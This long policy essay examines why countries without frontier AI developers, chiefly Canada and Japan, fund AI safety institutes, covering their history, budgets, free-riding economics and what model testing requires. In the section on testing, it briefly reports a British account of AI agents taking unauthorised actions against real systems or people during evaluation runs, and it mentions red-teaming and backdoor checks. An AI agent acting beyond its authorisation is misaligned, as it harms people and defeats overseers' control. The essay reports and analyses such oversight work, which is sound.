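# Why countries without frontier AI developers fund AI safety institutes

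## AI safety institutes and countries without frontier developers

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies, tests for or advises on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India, Australia and Germany have since set up or announced their own, under various names, and Kenya belongs to an international network with most of them.

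Nearly all frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, are American or Chinese. Of the countries just listed, only the United States clearly has any, so it is curious that the others spend public money studying models that somebody else designs, trains and releases. If an institute in Ottawa finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, users everywhere benefit, including those whose governments paid nothing, so a Canadian taxpayer can fairly ask what the institute does for Canadians.

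"At or near the highest capability" is vague, so lawmakers have looked for something they can count. In Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, California's legislature defined a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model on which other products can build) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses on a given piece of text) times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations. That model would be very large by most standards, but training it would take about one-eleventh of the operations in California's threshold.

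### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that all three were technical organisations inside government, with a mandate specifically for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly ran structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, for instance whether it will help a novice with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also did research, worked on standards and dealt with counterparts abroad.

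Canada has an AI safety institute but none of the largest AI laboratories. The institute runs its research in two streams, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister. In the first, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research awards grants to outside scientists, who work on problems such as fabricated evidence in Canadian courts and AI models' bias against minority dialects. In the second, the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. The institute had begun thirteen of these, on subjects from deepfake detection to autonomous AI agents. It also joined evaluations led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, contributing tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

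The institutes' less visible work includes guidance. In July 2026 the Canadian institute published advice on what evaluators should disclose. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the advice is to state the aim and method of a test clearly and withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

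A regulator can require a company to act and penalise one that refuses, whereas an institute depends largely on what developers agree to show it. In Germany the two overlap. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network agency, took over market surveillance under the European Union's AI Act on 29 July 2026, and it also handles complaints. The same agency supplies half of the core of Germany's new institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that a developer lending the institute an unreleased model may fear that the agency will use what it learns to ask the European Commission for enforcement. They suggest that the institute pass on only general findings about risk, and nothing specific to one developer.

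AI safety institutes and regulators differ in function, but one organisation can perform both functions, as the European Union's AI Office does. It enforces rules for the whole European market, has a unit for AI safety, and represents the EU among the institutes.

### From a British taskforce to an international network

The institute model originated in Britain. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the same month it hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States also announced an institute that month, and Japan established one in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three institutes the first wave and trace them all to the process leading up to the Bletchley summit.

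The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, made AI safety institutes, originally a British idea, something governments could be expected to have. Participants issued a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science, pledging to support such institutes and build networks between them. Singapore designated its institute that month. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one: the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. South Korea, India, Australia and Germany came later, and none of the four is home to a company that meets the Californian threshold.

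On 21 November 2024 ten members met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, "the Network" from here on. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, the other country with frontier developers, was not among them. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) the members described themselves as technical organisations and set four priorities:

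- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing relevant results;
- testing, including joint exercises and common good practice;
- guidance, such as shared ways of interpreting test results;
- inclusion, meaning that countries "at all levels of development" should get information and technical tools.

The wording is noncommittal throughout. Members "plan" and "intend" to do things, often "where appropriate", and none is required to pay, test a particular model or hand over results. A government could have joined while taking on very few obligations, so membership alone is weak evidence of commitment.

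After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The British institute had already become the AI Security Institute, a change that TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presents as a turn towards cyber risk. The American body has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called CAISI, the same abbreviation as Canada's institute. NIST (2026), the American centre's parent agency, wrote in February that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in Network discussions.

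In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul with the same ten members and completed its first guidance document, on good practice for independent evaluators. It covers topics such as how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities in a test.

### Which countries are non-host states

A non-host state is a country where no frontier developer has its headquarters, so it cannot regulate models in the place where companies develop them. Applying this definition requires deciding how capable a company's models must be for it to count as a frontier developer, and what counts as a headquarters.

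*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit test of whether a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer. A jurisdiction hosts none if no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. The paper relies on published third-party estimates because developers often do not disclose the true figures. Its twenty jurisdictions include nine of the Network's ten members, all except the United States, so almost all of the members host no developer of the models the Network exists to measure.

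Schwab and colleagues use the term "AI middle power", which is narrower than non-host state. It covers jurisdictions that lack a frontier developer but still have influence through their market, regional position or rule-making. Other writers reserve the term for advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject that usage because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting obligations for AI providers that are among the most demanding in the sample.

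Canada is the most disputed case. It has Cohere, a Toronto company that trains and sells its own large language models. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) described the country as home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world". That September, Prime Minister Mark Carney put Canada at the forefront of AI with France, China and the United States. The journalist Nichols (2026) grouped Cohere and the French company Mistral with Anthropic and OpenAI as "major developers" in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

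Schwab and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that Cohere and Mistral both fall below the threshold, and they class Canada and France as boundary cases on the non-host side. Experts interviewed for *Canada’s place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) broadly agreed. Sean Mullin, a former adviser in the Prime Minister's Office, put China and the United States in a top tier of their own and saw a good argument for placing Canada and France in the tier below. Elsewhere in the same strategy, Canadian officials wrote more modestly of "a foundation model firm". The two descriptions are compatible if "frontier" means only that a company trains large general models from scratch. The stricter meaning is more useful for explaining why Canada funds an institute, because Ottawa can regulate Cohere at the source but can't do the same with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

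The same reasoning applies to France. Its government can oversee Mistral, a domestic company, and perhaps favour it, but has no authority over how the leading American and Chinese models are developed.

South Korea has several model builders, including LG, Naver and SK Telecom, and its government has funded a programme to produce sovereign models. Schwab and colleagues include the country in their sample, which under their rule means they found no Korean developer above the threshold. They do not discuss it as a boundary case when setting out the test. South Korea counts as a non-host state here, though one sufficiently large training run would change that. The same applies to Canada and France.

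The United Kingdom is a borderline case under the other half of the definition. Google DeepMind trains frontier models and has its head office in London, but it belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company, so Britain counts as a host only if one goes by the location of the laboratory rather than its parent. Schwab and colleagues include the United Kingdom in their sample, so they evidently go by the parent. That is defensible, because Alphabet ultimately decides where to train models and whether to release them. But the laboratory's leaders and many of its researchers work in London, which gives Parliament real leverage of a kind that neither Singapore nor Kenya has. British conduct is therefore weak evidence about why non-host states fund institutes, even though Britain invented the institute model.

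Another weakness of the test is that it counts computing operations, while governments worry about capability. Forster cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put private AI investment in 2025 at US$286 billion in the United States and US$12.4 billion in China, yet found that the gap in model performance between the two had effectively closed. Private investment is an incomplete measure of what a country spends, but the comparison suggests that greater resources don't always produce more capable models. A company could reach the frontier with so little compute that the Californian threshold would not cover it.

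### The institutes country by country

The bodies in the table share a label but are organised differently. Some are offices in a ministry, one is a designated university centre, and Germany's is for now an arrangement between two agencies. Araujo and colleagues give the founding dates of the Japanese and Singaporean bodies. The UK AI Security Institute gives the names that the Singaporean, Canadian and French bodies were using in July 2026.

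| Country | Current name | Founded | Ministry or host | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision; agreements with two research bodies | Active; expansion promised in 2026 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Designation of an existing centre | Active |
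| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, with the Cabinet Office | Government decision | Network member |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | Government decision; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute | Network member |
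| Kenya | No institute named in Network documents | Joined the Network in November 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Network member |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Network member since 2024; institute due to open in early 2026 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Outside the Network in July 2026 |
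| Germany | AISI Deutschland | Decided June 2026, announced August 2026 | Digital and interior ministries | National Security Council decision; permanent legal form open | First phase under way in Berlin |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | Government decision; no separate legal entity | Active |

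Unlike South Korea's institute, most of the others are based on decisions that a later cabinet could reverse without parliament's approval, so their survival depends on continuing political support.

Germany's institute is the newest. The National Security Council decided to create it on 8 June 2026, more than two years after Germany endorsed the Seoul statement, and the government announced it on 31 August. Invest in Berlin, the city's investment portal, reports that the digital and interior ministries set it up jointly. The Federal Office for Information Security covers cybersecurity and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety. Pralle and colleagues propose turning the institute into a limited company owned by the federal government, partly so that it can pay salaries that AI specialists will accept.

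Canada had not renamed its AI safety institute as of mid-October 2026, although accounts from that year disagree on this. The institute calls itself the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute on its own page, and ministers used the short form, "Canadian AI Safety Institute", in the national strategy. The clearest evidence is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), a joint statement of 13 October that names the Canadian AI *Safety* Institute beside the UK AI *Security* Institute. The two governments are very unlikely to have kept that difference by accident. The British version, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), uses the same two names.

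The confusion over the institute's name seems to date from its launch. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) quotes one speaker calling it the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". Translation is a likely cause, since the French name uses *sécurité*, which can mean safety or security.

It is less clear whether Kenya has an AI safety institute. The Network's founders described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" without saying which members were which. The UK AI Security Institute later wrote of "Institutes" in all ten jurisdictions, and Canadian officials wrote of "equivalent offices". None of them named a Kenyan body. Kenya presumably has some office that represents it in the Network, but membership gives no reason to assume a working institute with staff who test models.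 Australia, for example, helped to found the Network a year before its government announced an institute.

### Six candidate motives

In September 2025, Canadian officials prepared an answer for their minister explaining why the government had created its AI safety institute. The note, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, begins with public trust, followed by scientific understanding of risk and tools to address it. A prepared answer is better evidence of how a government wants to explain its spending than of why it decided to spend the money.

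Six motives are plausible. A government may want to judge foreign models for itself instead of relying on a developer or an ally. It may want to protect its people from harms that foreign developers have little reason to look for, such as failures in local languages. It may hope that public testing will build enough trust for people and firms to adopt AI. It may want to influence international standards and rules while they are still being written. It may want diplomatic standing, closer ties with allies, or simply an institute like those its peers already have. Or it may want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would reach its citizens wherever it began, even if other countries benefit without contributing.

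## What the institutes cost and why free-riding would predict less

The more the institutes cost, the stronger any of these motives has to be to explain the funding, but the published figures are easy to misread. A government announces a sum, allocates it over several years and passes part of it to outside researchers, who spend it even later. The announced sum can therefore be many times what an institute had available in any one year. Canada has published enough to trace the money through most of these stages.

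### Canada's two lots of C$50 million

In April 2024 the Canadian government proposed C$50 million for an AI safety institute. The money covers five years from 2024-25, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024*. That is C$10 million a year, or roughly 24 cents for each of Canada's about 41.5 million residents.

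The national strategy of June 2026 promised the institute a further C$50 million, bringing the total to C$100 million. In a briefing dated four days after the strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists the original C$50 million under the 2024 budget and calls the new sum "additional". Neither the strategy's commitment nor the briefing says how long the new money is meant to last. Over five years, it would add another 24 cents per resident a year. If the government meant it to run out in 2029, along with the original sum, it would add about 40 cents a year.

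More than half of the first C$50 million appears to be research funding. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the government awarded C$27 million through the institute to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). If all of that comes out of the original budget, C$23 million is left for the National Research Council's projects and the institute's own office in the ministry. The office handles policy coordination and international engagement, according to a November 2024 briefing by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Canada has published the institute's budget but no official headcount, which is missing from both that briefing and the fuller one of September 2025.

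CIFAR has committed its C$27 million share slowly. During 2025 it awarded C$2.4 million to twelve projects, less than half of the C$5.4 million a year that an even pace over five years would require. In February 2026 it committed C$1 million to four more projects, each receiving up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A month later it awarded a little over C$1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). By the end of the second of the five budget years, these awards totalled about C$4.4 million, a sixth of CIFAR's share, and the researchers will receive the money over several years. Canada promised C$1.20 per resident in total, and the awards through CIFAR, its largest channel, came to 11 cents per resident. This is only weak evidence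 of reluctance, because new grant programmes usually start slowly.

### Japan, Britain and the cost per resident

Japan's government has been unusually frank about how little it used to spend. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft plan for strengthening the institute, gives a staff of 31, including people who also hold other posts. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo. The plan describes both that staff and a supplementary budget of ¥380 million for the 2024 fiscal year, about ¥3 per resident, as overwhelmingly smaller than the British and American equivalents.

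The 2025 supplementary budget raised the sum to ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much. Part of this funds wider research, such as a national laboratory's work on the safety of robots that work alongside people. The budget also pays for the institute's own test facilities and its tools for checking Japanese-language output. Officials aim for 60 staff within about a year and 100 within three, and in December 2025 the prime minister asked for 200, a size comparable to Britain's institute. These are targets, and in April the ministries were still discussing which thirteen officials to lend.

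Supplementary budgets are one-off. The governing party has asked for stable operating grants from two ministries, which suggests that the institute did not have them. However, the official figures leave out substantial help in kind. Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes a structure of twelve ministries and five research organisations around a small secretariat. One of the five, the National Institute of Informatics, built datasets for making Japanese models' output safer, which the safety institute then supplied to other countries under its own name. The cost of that work was presumably recorded in another organisation's accounts.

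Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a large institute costs. The British science ministry budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and plans £60 million in each of the following four years, though it warns that these figures are a guide and may differ from final spending (DSIT, 2025). According to the Japanese plan, the institute has more than 200 staff, including 90 specialists, and a target of 300. The institute also reports more than £15 million in grant funding for work outside the institute.

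The table converts these sums at round exchange rates of ¥150, 75 pence and C$1.39 to the US dollar. The American figure comes from the Japanese plan and dates from 2024, when the US institute had about 30 staff.

| Institute and period | Money | Status | Per resident per year | In US cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024-25 to 2028-29 | C$50 million | Allocated over five years | C$0.24 | 17 |
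| Canada, with the June 2026 money | C$100 million | Half of it announced, period unknown; five years assumed for each half | C$0.48 | 35 |
| Japan, 2024 supplementary budget | ¥380 million | Allocated | ¥3 | 2 |
| Japan, 2025 supplementary budget | ¥8.8 billion | Allocated once, includes commissioned research | ¥72 | 48 |
| United Kingdom, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Planned | £0.86 | 115 |
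| United States, 2024 | US$10 million | Budget for one year | US$0.03 | 3 |

Per head, Canada's original budget was about a seventh of Britain's, and Japan's was about a fiftieth. The jump in Japan's spending took it above Canada's, at least for one year.

Spending by other countries is harder to compare. Australia allocated A$29.9 million to its institute in its National AI Plan of December 2025, a little over one Australian dollar per resident in total. Spread over four years, that would be about 27 Australian cents per resident a year, close to Canada's original level. Singapore's best-known figure is the S$50 million that two public agencies put into the Digital Trust Centre in 2022. The government designated the centre as its safety institute only two years later, so the money was for research on trustworthy technology in general and can't be treated as the institute's budget.

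France, Germany, India and South Korea run their institutes inside or across larger bodies, so the table has no reliable figures for the institutes alone. Kenya has no named institute, and therefore no budget or headcount to compare. Taking part in the Network may cost it little more than some officials' time and travel.

### The argument that they should pay less

These are small amounts, but a well-known argument in economics implies that they should be smaller. Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, and a public good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from anyone else and that one user does not use up for others. Applied to the institutes, the argument has four premises:

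1. Safer frontier models are a public good, enjoyed in every country where people use them.
2. A small country's money barely changes how safe the models are.
3. Other governments, and the developers themselves, will pay for safety work anyway.
4. A government counts only the benefits to its own citizens.

It follows that such a government should contribute little or nothing.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they contribute. Olson thought the problem gets worse as the group grows, but described two main ways to overcome it. One member may care enough to pay for the shared benefit alone, or contributors may receive a "selective incentive", something that non-contributors do not get. For example, a trade union may win higher pay for a whole workplace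 but give legal help only to its members.

A year later Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied the theory to NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. If deterrence protects every ally, the largest ally will want so much for its own protection that the small ones can safely spend less. They found that the larger economies in the alliance tended to devote a greater share of national income to defence.

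In a simplified version of their model, G is what all countries together spend on testing frontier models, and S(G) is the safety this buys. Each extra pound buys less safety than the one before. If country i values a unit of safety at v_i pounds, a self-interested government spends until v_i × S′(G) = 1, where S′(G) is the safety bought by the last pound. Beyond that point, another pound brings less than a pound of benefit at home.

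Suppose Britain has spent enough on safety that one more pound would bring it just £1 of benefit, and that each country values safety in proportion to its population. The same pound would bring 59 pence of benefit to Canada, which has about 59 per cent of Britain's population, and 9 pence to Singapore. Neither Canada nor Singapore has a reason to contribute, although the pound would be worth £1.68 to the three countries together. The small countries therefore pay nothing, and the group buys too little safety. In Olson and Zeckhauser's own model, small allies do contribute something, though less than their share, because a country that saves money on the shared good is richer and may spend some of the saving on more of it.

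Spending doesn't fit this prediction well. If countries were free-riding, the United States, with nearly five times Britain's population, would value safety most and pay the most, and Britain would rely on American spending. In the table, Britain plans to spend about eight times what the American institute had in 2024, and Canada paid more per person than the United States did. The American figure is old and leaves out what American companies spend on testing their own models, which may be far more than all the institutes' budgets combined. But if the shared good is government testing, the United States was among the countries that paid least, despite benefiting most. Only Japan before 2025 looks like a textbook free-rider, and its government decided to stop free-riding.

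### Where the premises hold and where they fail

A repaired model is close to a pure public good, since users everywhere get the safer version whoever paid for the testing. But an institute can keep its findings or share them only with chosen partners, and the British one describes its audience as policymakers "across the UK and allied governments". A government that contributes nothing may therefore get the safer model without learning what was wrong with the old one. Some of the work also concerns national problems, like the Canadian research on fabricated evidence in Canadian courts or the Japanese tools for Japanese text, and no foreign institute has much reason to do it. So the first premise is true of only part of an institute's work, and probably not the larger part in Canada's case.

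On the second premise, Canada's C$10 million a year is a small but not negligible share, about 7 per cent, of the combined annual spending of the Canadian, British, American and (pre-expansion) Japanese institutes. But a country's share of the money can be a poor guide to its share of the results. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods differ in how contributions combine. With some, such as a flood wall built in sections by different landowners, the weakest contribution decides how safe everyone is, while with others the best one does. Finding a flaw in a model depends mostly on the best contribution, because once one team has found it, a second discovery adds little beyond confirmation. A small institute would therefore add almost nothing to the world's safety by running the same tests as the British one with fewer people and perhaps worse access to the models.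 It would contribute more by looking for flaws in areas the British institute doesn't test.

The Japanese plan supports this pessimism about small budgets. In it, officials concluded that the institute had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations, had not checked models for hidden backdoors, and had produced guidance for companies instead. They blamed a shortage of staff and money. For ¥3 per resident, Japan was getting useful documents, some made by contractors and partner laboratories, and very little testing. The second premise therefore held for Japan. But a government whose contribution is too small to matter can increase it instead of dropping it, as Japan did.

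Other countries do pay, so the third premise holds, but they pay for their own purposes and only for as long as they choose. DSIT intends to "maintain current operations" at the British institute, but its funding is held at £60 million a year until 2030 and will buy less each year as prices rise. DSIT has also reserved the right to move money between programmes. The Japanese officials describe the American centre as having turned towards national security and competitiveness. A country that leaves testing to these two bodies gets the tests that the British and American governments want to run, on their timetable.

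Canada contributed C$1 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund, led by the British institute, for research on keeping AI systems within human intentions. The Japanese plan puts the whole fund at about ¥3 billion, so Canada supplied about 4 per cent. Canada could easily have been a free-rider, since Britain was already paying. Brooks reports, however, that the Canadian money supports four Canadian research projects. Anyone may read the results, but the salaries, the trained students and the contacts with the British institute stay in Canada. In Olson's terms, these local benefits are selective incentives. Canadian and German money for LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, raises a similar question about whether the funders gain more than shared research.

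The fourth premise is too strict, since most governments spend something on foreign aid, but it is close to how the governments that fund the institutes defend them in public. CIFAR called its first annual review *Building Safe AI for Canadians*. Under the Japanese plan, the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Officials who saw the money mainly as a gift to humanity would probably have chosen other words, though a finance ministry is easier to persuade with domestic benefits than with foreign ones.

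Canada's record in NATO is a useful check on the theory, because there the same country did roughly what Olson and Zeckhauser predicted. Canada met NATO's benchmark of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence only in 2025-26, for the first time since the end of the Cold War, according to the Government of Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), the safety and sovereignty chapter of November's budget. The government concedes there that Canada underinvested in defence for too long, and attributes the change to a more dangerous world. NATO also has a published target and a dominant ally that complains loudly when others miss it.

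The Network has no target and nobody to enforce one, so by this comparison Canada should free-ride even more on AI safety. Yet it paid within months of the first summits and has since doubled the commitment. The sums are so different, though, that the comparison may prove little. Two per cent of Canada's GDP is around C$64 billion a year, more than 6,000 times the institute's original annual budget. Cabinets argue for years over sums like that, but few ministers will have spent long considering whether they could save C$10 million by relying on other countries.

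### How small a benefit would be enough

Even a government that accepts all four premises might pay, if the danger to its own people is large enough. Let p be the fall in the chance of a national catastrophe that results from the spending, V the value of what the country would lose in that catastrophe, and c the cost. The spending is worthwhile on national grounds alone when

p × V > c.

Estimating V requires a monetary value for deaths. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay C$1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay C$10 million to prevent one expected death. In its 2007 guide to cost-benefit analysis, Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat recommended a value of C$6.1 million in 2004 prices, or about C$10 million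 after inflation.

The original C$50 million therefore breaks even if it saves five Canadian lives in expectation. The required p depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill:

| Deaths in Canada | V | Break-even p for C$50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | C$10 billion | 1 in 200 |
| 10,000 | C$100 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 415,000 (1 per cent of residents) | C$4.15 trillion | 1 in 83,000 |
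| 41.5 million (everyone) | C$415 trillion | 1 in 8.3 million |

Including the money promised in June 2026 doubles each of these probabilities. The method is unreliable for the last row, because people's willingness to pay for slightly safer cars is weak evidence of the value of a whole country, and C$415 trillion is about 130 times what Canada produces in a year. The calculation also leaves out injuries, economic damage and future generations, and counting them would lower the break-even probability further.

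The break-even of one in 8.3 million, which looks very easy to meet, depends only on the cost and the size of the disaster, not on the institute's staff, its access to models or whether developers listen to it. An institute that did no work would have the same break-even, and so would any other C$50 million scheme whose promoters said it might prevent the death of every Canadian.

To judge whether the spending achieves the required p, one has to estimate p separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe killing everyone in Canada is 1 in 100, that testing by the world's institutes would uncover the decisive flaw 1 time in 100, that the developer would fix it half the time, and that in 1 case in 100 nobody would have found it without Canada. Multiplying these gives a p of 1 in 2 million, about four times the required p. If the last guess were 1 in 1,000 instead, p would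 be too low. Nobody can measure which of those two guesses is closer to the truth, and the free-riding argument is in effect a claim that the last factor is close to zero. The true p could even be negative, if a government's clean test result made people trust a dangerous model.

Canada could also spend the C$50 million on something else. If better road barriers would save ten lives for the same money, an institute that saves five in expectation is a poor choice even though it breaks even. And if the aim is only to lower the risk of catastrophe, Canada might do better to give the whole sum to the British institute, which already has the staff and the access. The calculation can justify paying for safety somewhere, but it doesn't explain why Canada, Japan and Singapore each wanted its own institute.

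An institute is harder to justify in a smaller country. A competent testing team costs about the same in Singapore as in Canada, but Singapore has roughly a seventh of the people to protect, so its break-even p is about seven times as high. By this reasoning, Singapore should have been among the last countries to set up an institute, but it was among the first.

Two explanations remain, and both may be partly true. One is that the sums are too small to need much justification. The institute took about 2 per cent of the C$2.4 billion in AI measures that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists under the 2024 budget, most of which went on computing power. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the institute's new C$50 million in June 2026 came alongside C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses. According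 to the department's strategy, the government is also spending C$50 million over five years on AI matching for its online job bank and related training, which can be explained without a theory of collective action. At 24 cents a head, mild public worry about AI or a minister's wish to have something to bring to a summit would be enough to explain the institute's funding.

The other explanation is that a good part of the benefit is national, so a government that doesn't pay doesn't get it. The small cost accounts well for Canada's first C$50 million and Japan's ¥380 million. It accounts less well for both governments' decisions to pay more after they had seen what a small institute could do, in Japan's case with an explicit plan to build testing capacity at home. A government content to free-ride would not have increased its funding.

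## Judging AI models built abroad

Part of the money Japan's government added in 2025 pays for test facilities inside its own AI safety institute. The government hopes to use them to evaluate models built abroad for itself, so that officials don't have to take an American developer's word that a model is safe or wait for a British report.

Being able to judge a model is separate from having the power to act on that judgement, for instance by refusing to buy the model, keeping it off the market or ordering its developer to change it. A minister can ban a chatbot even if nobody in the country has tested it. If an institute finds a serious flaw in a model, the developer may not have to fix it.

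A test of an AI model is worth paying for only if the result might change what somebody does. Suppose a ministry is considering a foreign model for handling welfare claims. A sound model would save $100 million, a flawed one would do $300 million of harm, and officials put the chance of a flaw at 10 per cent. If the ministry buys without testing, the expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or $60 million. Now suppose it can use a test that catches half of all flaws and never rejects a sound model. If it would turn down a model that failed, the expected gain rises to 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 300, or $75 million, so it should pay up to $15 million for the test.

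### What a government needs in order to test a model

Staff are probably the scarcest resource. Even the American centre and the EU's AI Office have only about 60 each, according to the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) by J-AISI, Japan's institute. The report attributes J-AISI's own trouble in hiring partly to the terms that Japan can offer civil servants. Institutes also need experts in fields other than programming. For example, a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons needs a biologist to write the questions and mark the answers.

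Testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, but testers must repeat each question many times because the model's answers can vary. If a model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Covering ten languages takes 30,000 attempts, and testers may have to start again when a new version of the model is released. This takes little computing power with a chatbot, but a single attempt can last hours with an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools.

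Some tests are much harder to run than others. In red-teaming, skilled attackers try to get past a model's safeguards. In human uplift testing, researchers give the same task to people with and without the model and measure how much the model helps. Uplift tests come closest to what a government wants to know about weapons, but they need human volunteers and careful design. Schwab and colleagues searched official documents from twenty jurisdictions and found only two documents that mention uplift testing: the EU's code of practice and the British institute's description of its own approach.

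Tests of agents can also go wrong. Schwab and colleagues cite a British account from July 2026 of ten evaluation runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people, with nineteen such events in total. A government that wants to test the strongest agents therefore has to pay for a secure place to do it.

An institute's access to a model depends mostly on the developer. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but its safeguards hide some of what it can do, and the developer may be able to see the questions. Testing a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires an agreement with the developer. But if a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are public, an institute can run it on its own machines without permission. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models.

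Some tests also require classified knowledge of threats. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps real attackers find hard, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies hold much of that knowledge. Japan AI Safety Institute lists several security bodies on its governing council, including the defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat. Having such a wide range of partner organisations also causes problems, because they follow different rules for handling information, and J-AISI admits that it struggles to respond quickly. Singapore's institute would probably find secret work even harder because it is based in a university.

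### The argument for a national institute

The case for paying for all this at home has four premises:

1. Governments have to decide whether to buy foreign models, permit them or defend against them.
2. Developers' own claims are not a good enough basis for these decisions.
3. Allied governments will not share everything they learn.
4. A national institute can supply what is missing.

A government can't delay its defences until it has decided whether to buy or permit an AI model, because a model that finds security holes in software threatens a country's banks even if nobody there is allowed to use it. The writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks that countries without a frontier developer have little hope of constraining the companies and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. That is a good reason for Canada not to try to regulate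 OpenAI. But decisions about use need evidence too, so Leicht's argument still leaves a role for an institute, which should test finished products in hospitals and tax offices more than the raw abilities of unreleased models.

Developers know their models best and lose customers if a product fails badly, but they also profit from sales, and outsiders can't always tell caution from marketing. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, from general release because hackers might exploit it. Some critics called this a ploy to convince customers that the technology was indispensable, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. A government without access to the model had no good way to tell whether Anthropic or its critics were right.

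This shows that a government needs an independent evaluator, but that evaluator could be a private company rather than a publicly funded institute. Officials would still have to choose the company and understand its report, but a handful of specialists could do that.

### What Britain and America could share

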